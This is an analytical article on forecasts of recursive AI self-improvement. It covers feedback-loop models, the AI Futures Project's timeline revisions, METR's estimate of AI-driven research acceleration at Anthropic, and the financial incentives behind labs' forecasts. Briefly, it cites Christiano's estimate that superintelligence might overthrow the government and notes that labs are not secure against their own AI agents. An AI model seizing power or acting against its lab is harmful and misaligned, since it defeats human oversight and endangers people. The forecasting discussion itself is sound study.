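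Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people that each patient infects:

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next model, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose an improvement could make research 6% more productive, two thirds of that gain reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 5% harder. The reproduction number is then 4/5, or 0.8, so the effect of each gain shrinks from one model to the next. If a company improved its testing so that the whole gain reached the next model, without making its current model any more intelligent,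 the number would be 6/5, or 1.2. That is above the threshold of 1, so the effect would grow.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while remaining below the threshold, or cross it before anyone notices an acceleration. The time needed to develop a new model also limits growth, because the effect of a gain can grow by a factor of at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research the company does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year.

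The reproduction number can also fall again. As researchers exhaust one approach, progress gets harder until the number drops below 1, and it stays there until someone finds a new approach. Competing labs also learn from one another, so the industry's number can be above 1 even when each lab's own number is below it. For example, if two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, their combined number is 1.1.

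Burtsev ran scenarios with values he chose for illustration. In the one where AI gave research no help, superintelligence came 72 years after AGI. Weak feedback that never reached the threshold cut the gap to 53 years, and the strongest feedback cut it to less than six months. The scenarios are poor evidence for any date, but they show how much the timing depends on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured directly.

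### Ramez Naam's case

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is usually optimistic about technology. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

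Naam refers to the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, yet they found that the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Much of the gap could come from how uplift is converted into research output. They get 9% by treating an uplift of 4 as if all research had become four times as productive, although they note that research output usually rises less than uplift does. If labour accounts for a third of research, an uplift of 4 raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6. That gives about 3% per point, roughly a fifth of the threshold, which is the lower end of Naam's range. But if labour can easily replace computing power, his estimate is much too pessimistic.

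*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's supporting arguments. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Better AI brings smaller and smaller speed-ups, and faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet of an acceleration.

METR's November assessment, which used data that Naam couldn't have seen, has since weakened his last argument, the one about short tasks. The limit on task length has been rising quickly. The assessment doesn't refute his main claim, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research for a while.

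The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas share Naam's concern about costs. Smith reports that they found AI progress had accelerated but each unit of progress had become more expensive. A rising cost is compatible with either outcome, since ideas get harder to find in both columns of the table above. The outcome depends on how steeply the cost rises. If each doubling of software quality takes 50% more research effort than the one before, r is about 1.7, and if it takes four times as much, r is 0.5. The argument is stronger when the money is spent on chips, because better software can supply more AI researchers but can't manufacture computers.

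In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects more agents and computing power to bring more friction and repeated work, which means a low λ in the growth equation. He also cites Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand intelligence better, which means a high β. Even if Lambert is right about both, there could still be an explosion if λ remained larger than β.

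The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research resembles mathematics. As Smith quotes him, AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes such results to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from different fields. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has answers a computer can check, and says today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs.

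The comparison with mathematics works best for research that can be tested quickly and with little computing power. A computer can check a proof this way, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches to a theorem. But testing a new training method may take weeks on a large share of a company's chips, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Patel's argument gives good reason to expect AI to become an excellent researcher, but AI would still have to run these experiments.

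### The measurement that would separate them

The most useful measurement is how much more research a team produces with a better model when staff and computing power stay the same. A lab could randomly assign similar research teams to four groups. Two groups would use the lab's newest model and two would use the previous one. In each pair, one group would get twice as much computing power for experiments. The lab would then compare how much each group improved the efficiency of its training methods.

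To run such a trial, a lab would have to give up control over some of its scarcest resource. It would also have to repeat the trial with later models, since the gain per point changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest easier options. Labs could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. They could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on how much they spend running AI researchers. More benchmark scores would help much less, because rapid progress can come from extra spending as well as from AI improving AI.

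If the newest model raised output by well over 15% per point even in the group without extra computing power, Davidson's case for a software explosion would look strong. If it helped only the group with twice the computing power, the pace of progress would depend mostly on how fast companies could get more chips, as Naam's argument about resources implies.

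## What forecasting models say and why they changed

No lab has run a trial that shows how much a better model adds to research. Forecasters therefore take the data that exist, guess the rest and calculate a date. The AI Futures Project has published such forecasts since April 2025 and explained each revision, so readers can see which evidence changed the date. It pushed its forecast dates back by several years at the end of 2025, then moved them earlier three times in 2026.

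| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation | 2027 | 2030 | First model, published with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
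| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to time horizons |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The last change is larger than it looks because a SAR is a stronger milestone than an AC and comes later in the model. In August, Lifland gave even odds of an AC by January 2030. Less than three months later, he thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, so his forecast had moved by more than two years. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already given even odds of a SAR before 2029, so his forecast moved by about one year.

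### *AI 2027* and the first revision

Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wrote the scenario because nobody had given a plausible account of AI's development through to its end. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario at launch. Agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

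The model behind the scenario gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than an AC. With Lifland's own settings it gave December 2028, but he put his median at 2030 to allow for mistakes that nobody had found yet.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later than before. Most of the change came from correcting the old model's assumption that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all the coding, rather than from AI progressing more slowly than the team expected. One author told a reader in a comment on the project's blog that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029", which matches Kokotajlo's median.

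METR's November 2026 estimate also concerns how much AI helps before full automation. If METR is right, the December correction made this part of the model less accurate.

### Coding, research taste and takeoff

The December model has three stages and runs thousands of simulated futures, each with different values for the unknowns, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of these values and the others are intuitive guesses, so each forecaster enters their own.

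The coding stage starts from METR's time horizons. A forecaster guesses how long a horizon an AC would need and extends the trend until it reaches that length. The model then moves the date later to account for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and hiring, and earlier to account for AI's help with research and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. A system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to steepen at some point if such a system is possible.

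In the next stage, the lab has an AC and wants a SAR, so its progress is limited by research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from ten of them. If its AI systems choose experiments twice as well, the lab gains as much as it would from twice as many computers. This stage takes longer the further AI's research taste lags behind its coding ability when the AC arrives.

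The takeoff stage starts once AI does all the research. Progress keeps accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, a condition similar to the one in the growth equation. The stage ends with superintelligence, which the team defines as a system whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In December Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following an AC within one year and a 60% chance within three. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of an AC, because so few people have studied takeoff. In August the AI Futures Project added a delay it had left out, the time a company needs to train a new model before better software makes its AI more capable. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

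### Grading the scenario

The team also checks its forecasts by comparing *AI 2027* with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, counting from April 2025, the dates become:

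- start: 21 months / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
- end: 33 months / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

The grade depends on the averaging method. The team's preferred methods, which average over categories of prediction, gave 58 to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The 65% figure also depends on which quantities are averaged. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. The 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which show little about how useful AI is in practice. A member of the team replied that the revenue of frontier labs had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

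By August the AI Futures Project had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. It said the uplift score was poor partly because it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the American leader; one analysis found a gap of seven months. But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were not yet secure against their own AI agents. The scenario's largest error was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, which had not risen.

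### From time horizons to uplift

The revision in April 2026 followed several months of unexpectedly fast progress in coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

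Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need. He had required an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered the task length to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings of the horizon, which at four months each brings the AC forward by about six months. That is roughly a third of the total change in his median, which moved by about a year and a half.

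The August forecast relied less on time horizons, partly because forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend should steepen, which has a large effect on the date. Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate uplift minus one. If uplift is now U, an AC needs an uplift of V, and uplift minus one doubles every d months, then

months until an AC = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how that result changes with the inputs.

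| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift an AC needs | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 20 | September 2029 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the AC by only four months, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The date depends far more on today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and both estimates rely largely on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months.

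However, the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 was the geometric mean from a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a model above Anthropic's long-term trend. After correcting for that, the team got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought growth was slower.

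The team's full model allows for faster growth as AI takes over more of the coding and starts to speed up research. This is partly why Kokotajlo's median, November 2027, was half a year earlier than this simple extrapolation.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one can estimate when an AC will arrive by guessing how much a company that had one would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because he guessed the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same model. The team admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

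The third author, Brendan Halstead, gave January 2029 as his median for an AC. His version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he thought was too confident and reduced to 60%. He worried, among other things, that AI systems might become more capable without becoming equally trustworthy, so people would still have to check their work.

In its August post, the team also settled on forecasting what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some members had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although the team's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such a slowdown.

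### From 1.9 to 1.7

From METR's figures, a pace of 1.9 with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. The arithmetic is short:

- extra pace: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
- extra pace due to AI: 80% × 0.9 = 0.72
- pace with only AI's contribution: 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7

The result is slightly lower if AI's contribution multiplies the others instead of adding to them. Anthropic's pace without AI would then be 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6. The uncertainty in METR's estimate has a much larger effect. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3, which would give results of 1.2 and 2.6 with the same 80% share.

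To compare this with *AI 2027*, the team used its model to reproduce the scenario's trend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the reproduced trend reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, so the real acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In August the same team had graded the scenario and found events running behind it. Both findings can be right, because the August grade mostly covered quantities such as revenue, benchmarks and computing power, and only a small part concerned how much AI speeds up research. That small part is what matters for RSI, so the overall grade was a poor guide to whether the loop was on schedule.

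### Six ways to date a SAR

The November update uses several methods, most of them much simpler than the team's full model.

| Method | Median or central date for a SAR | Does AI's help keep growing? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No |
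| Extend the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Only through the rising gain per point |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 | Yes |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR | February 2027 | Yes |

Extending the growth in research taste gives two dates, July 2027 and September 2027. One uses the team's central values, and the other includes the uncertainty in those values. Lifland and colleagues consider this a simplified version of their model. It assumes progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, and it still gives a SAR within about a year.

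The method based on uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. That may be too late, because the method assumes uplift grows exponentially, and uplift should rise faster than that when AI takes over the last few tasks that people do. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case mid-2028 is too early.

The team and Benjamin Todd both extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz reports that Todd projected Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If people have kept the hardest decisions for themselves, Claude's share will level off before it reaches 100%.

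The earliest date comes from the full model. The team kept only the simulated futures in which AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, a SAR arrived by February 2027. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

Evidence on AI's taste is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November trial, the models designed no useful evaluations. If AI's taste is worse than the surviving runs assume, the February forecast is too early.

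The team also tried a stricter filter, keeping only runs in which the pace was 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. The SAR came later in these runs because the pace rose more slowly than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

Taking all the methods together, every author thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

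### A result the model had given less than 4%

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, put the chance of a pace of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. METR reported its estimate less than three months later. Events this unlikely do sometimes happen, but a forecaster who sees one should suspect the model or the measurement.

A forecaster who fully believed the 4% would have put the odds against a pace of 1.7 at 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that forecaster should now think a pace of 1.7 more likely than not only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as likely if AI had caused that much acceleration as if it hadn't. Few people would say that, because METR gave a wide range and described the 80% as a guess. If the findings were five times as likely, the forecaster should raise the chance from 4% to about 17%.

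The forecasters could change their estimates so much only because they had never fully believed the model. They adjust its output every time they publish, which confirms this. Lifland had lengthened the model's timelines to allow for unknown mistakes, but correcting the mistake that turned up shortened them.

The surprise also weakens the case for the February 2027 date. That date comes from the small fraction of runs that fit METR's estimate, and it relies on the model for everything that follows. A model that badly underestimated how much AI speeds up research may also be wrong about how that speed-up turns into research taste. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations avoid much of this problem and give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

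### Forecasters who moved

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra put the median date for AGI at 2050, after estimating how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. In November 2026 Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning starts from how much AI must be helping researchers for capabilities to improve twice as fast:

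1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers have used up the easy ideas faster than before, so they now need even more help, perhaps 10 times.

She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She gets to a year by supposing that the next models raise the figure again, which would make the models after them arrive sooner. She calls the extrapolation naive, and it is a conditional statement rather than her median estimate.

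Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, superintelligence will be powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. That would remove one common reason to expect delay, which is that AI might need time to learn from the outside world. Since such a system could presumably also do AI research, his probability of a SAR by late 2027 should be at least a third.

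Greenblatt's estimates moved in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) looked back at arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. Progress had not been that fast. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical rate of every 210 days, and no model had brought a very large jump.

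In 2026 he concluded that he had underestimated AI on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that time horizons on such tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be four times as long. Horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are only a third to half as long as on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have a horizon of about six working weeks on tasks with a good automatic test, but only four to six hours on typical tasks inside a lab. Outsiders who see only the most impressive results could easily expect RSI too soon.

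Even after that change, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate surprised both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project. Their reasoning partly overlapped, because the project's Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's opinion when he set the doubling time of uplift.

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in 2026, mostly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected superintelligence to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

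Critics say that AI solves the mathematics problems it is given but doesn't invent new theories. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory may be worth more to them than a long list of answers. An AI company mainly wants a method that trains better models, and it can use one without knowing why it works. His example is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. An AI researcher he knows believes that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already described its main component. A system that tried many combinations of known ideas might find such methods sooner.

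After METR's report, Davidson moved strongly towards an early date for automated AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had thought and was improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Better models had added more labour than he expected, but he had learned less about whether labour can keep raising output when computing power for experiments runs short. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the claim that this shortage stops AI from helping much, but the shortage could still hold progress back later.

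Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought some people had gone too far. He kept the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50% and warned against expecting full superintelligence that year. He also found the size of the reaction odd, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months, and anyone who had believed them had little left to learn from METR. He was also cautious because, when growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot, and nobody has measured that rate precisely.

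### Forecasters who kept later dates

Ege Erdil still gives 2040 as his median for full automation. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even a 20% chance justified serious planning. Their medians make the disagreement look much larger than it is, because someone can give an event a 20% chance of happening within about two years and still have a median fourteen years away.

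Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported its findings. Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew much of that support. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as an explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive.

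He developed the point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), using an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If a company increases labour and computing by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour, and Tadepalli also concludes that the share is below half. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.4 instead of 1.7, which is much closer to the model's forecast. The gain from the extra computers could also be attributed to AI, since its help made them worth buying. But that part of the acceleration may not last, because a company can't keep moving computers to experiments indefinitely.

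Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they report. By the same equation, if AI made its researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing AI. He suspects its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. From that answer, he calculates that they work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

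The comparison somewhat understates AI's benefit, because GPT-5.2 was already a good coding model. The researchers were valuing the improvement since then, so their uplift over having no AI at all must be larger. Still, a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll, and the two companies' figures are too far apart for both to measure the same thing.

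He takes Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it among the leaders because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull ahead. Google's newest models then closed much of the gap in publicly released models, although its figures on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help already determined progress more than anything else, a company with less of it should have struggled to catch up.

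His remaining objection applies to superintelligence more than to RSI. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. Its report contains no evidence on whether a SAR would quickly become an expert in medicine, law or engineering, where data are harder to collect. Someone who expects that step to take many years could accept a forecast of a SAR in 2027 and still reject the team's estimate for AI that does all white-collar work.

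## How jobs, money and institutions shape the estimates

Critics of AI companies attribute executives' early dates to financial pressure. Companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", said Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). He thought that even warnings about AI help sell it, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for anyone else to run is asking people to depend on it.

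A person's job affects their income, what data they see, whom they talk to, which targets they have to meet and which laws they want. These influences should have different observable effects. If executives give early dates because they have better information, outsiders' estimates should move towards theirs when that information becomes public. If executives do it for money, their estimates should change when their finances do.

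### Inside the labs and at universities

In November 2026, Davidson, Lifland and Kokotajlo all came to expect automated AI research sooner after METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. This gives some support to the idea that access to information shapes the estimates. But Anthropic's own staff, who had access to the data, still disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

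Lab employees have also watched the technology change at close range. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years ago, as well as objections from those years that "just turned out to be false". They may be less likely to remember the promises that failed.

Some of the gap between companies and universities could exist even if nobody had private information. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers expect RSI by 2030, and nobody changes their mind. If 40% of those 200 join a lab, but only 10% of the other 800 do, the labs hire 80 from each group. Half of the labs' researchers then expect RSI by 2030, compared with 14%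 of those outside.

Some founders held their views before they had a company to promote. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimate. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Money can't easily explain those statements. But if people who already hold such views tend to found and join AI companies, agreement inside the companies is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers chosen at random.

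Former lab employees once had access to their lab's private information but no longer depend on the lab for a salary. The four whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on whether the path to automated research was clear. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and former employees may still own shares in the lab.

Academics have incentives too. A professor in the same study described scepticism as part of the culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." The same professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, so the culture hadn't determined his view. A lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. Wrongly predicting RSI for 2027 may also damage an academic's reputation for longer than wrongly dismissing it, a mistake many colleagues would share. This could help explain why so many forecasts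 from outside the labs underestimated the speed of progress, although decades of broken promises in AI also gave academics good reason for caution.

This scepticism was strong in early 2025. Barfield cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. An executive who expects AGI soon could still agree with that statement, because they may also expect new training methods before then.

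### What the speakers stand to gain

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. If Schmidt still owned roughly 1% of the company, his stake was worth about $15 billion. Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

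| Speaker | Position | Possible gain from an early date | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI; received no shares in its October 2025 restructuring | Capital, staff and customers for OpenAI | Missing a public target |
| Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan | Co-founders of Anthropic | A higher share price | Stricter regulation, lawsuits from investors |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company | A higher value for Google's AI business and its stake in Anthropic | Scientific reputation |
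| Eric Schmidt | Investor, former head of Google and government adviser | A higher value for his AI investments, support for his policies | Credibility |
| Yann LeCun | Founded a company that builds an alternative to language models | Very little | Doubts about his company's approach |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland | Work at a nonprofit and want AI development to slow | Attention and urgency for their cause | Reputation, if 2027 passes quietly |
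| University researchers | Depend on grants and peer review | More funding for AI research | Looking credulous |

In early 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on larger language models, LeCun was its chief AI scientist and said that such models would not reach human-level AI. He still says so now that he has a company that benefits if he is right. His current interest is a reason to check his arguments, but it can't be where they came from, because he held the same view at Meta.

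Hassabis's estimates are harder to interpret. He gives later dates than Anthropic's leaders, although his employer, Google, profits when Anthropic's value rises. He may be ignoring the money, or he may have less financial reason to give early dates, because Google can fund AI research from its other businesses and has less need to impress investors.

### OpenAI's target and its restructuring

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced its automated-researcher target in a livestream (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*) and completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. The restructuring gave Microsoft a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and removed a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). It also cleared a major obstacle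 to selling shares to the public, according to Semafor's *OpenAI completes restructure as for-profit company* (2025).

Even the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has a financial interest in the company's success. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it receives more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, and that the nonprofit would spend the money on philanthropy. So someone at OpenAI who cares only about the mission still has a reason to want a high valuation.

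The contract with Microsoft also gives OpenAI a reason to reach AGI early. Under the October terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an independent panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. A forecast doesn't affect those rights, though. On the day the terms were announced, Altman gave a target for an automated researcher but avoided giving a date for AGI.

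It proves little that OpenAI presented its research plans just after changing its structure, since a company would naturally do so then. OpenAI also set an interim deadline less than a year away, which it wouldn't have needed for a pure sales pitch, and said it had met that deadline.

The later changes to the definitions are better evidence that the target influenced what OpenAI said. Once a company has promised a research intern by September, its staff have a reason to choose a definition they can meet by then. The same pressure will apply to the automated researcher, which is due in March 2028. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a share offering, probably for 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun. Investors would then have to value the automated researcher before they could see whether OpenAI had built one.

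### Anthropic's warnings and its share offering

Anthropic warned about RSI and prepared to sell shares during the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Anthropic warns of a possible intelligence explosion |
| 1 June | It confidentially submits draft papers for a share offering |
| September | Amodei calls for AI development to slow down |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it may not recognise an acceleration until afterwards |
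| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and says that this model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |

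Axios called the May warning "a positioning play" as well as a real admission, because Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible lab. Clark replied that the company's motive had always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits. Anthropic (2026) submitted draft papers for a share offering less than four weeks later. But Kaplan had given a similar warning in December 2025, so the offering can't be the only reason for the May warning.

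Anthropic's S-1 filing describes RSI as a source of profit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop", meaning RSI, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thought the company played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) emphasised the length of the warnings and the phrase "existential risk to humanity". Both descriptions can be accurate, because most of those 90 pages may cover ordinary commercial risks.

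Anthropic can meet its threshold either by observing that its pace of progress has doubled or by expecting it to double. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would act late. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement, so anyone who followed only the company's newsroom would have missed the statement.

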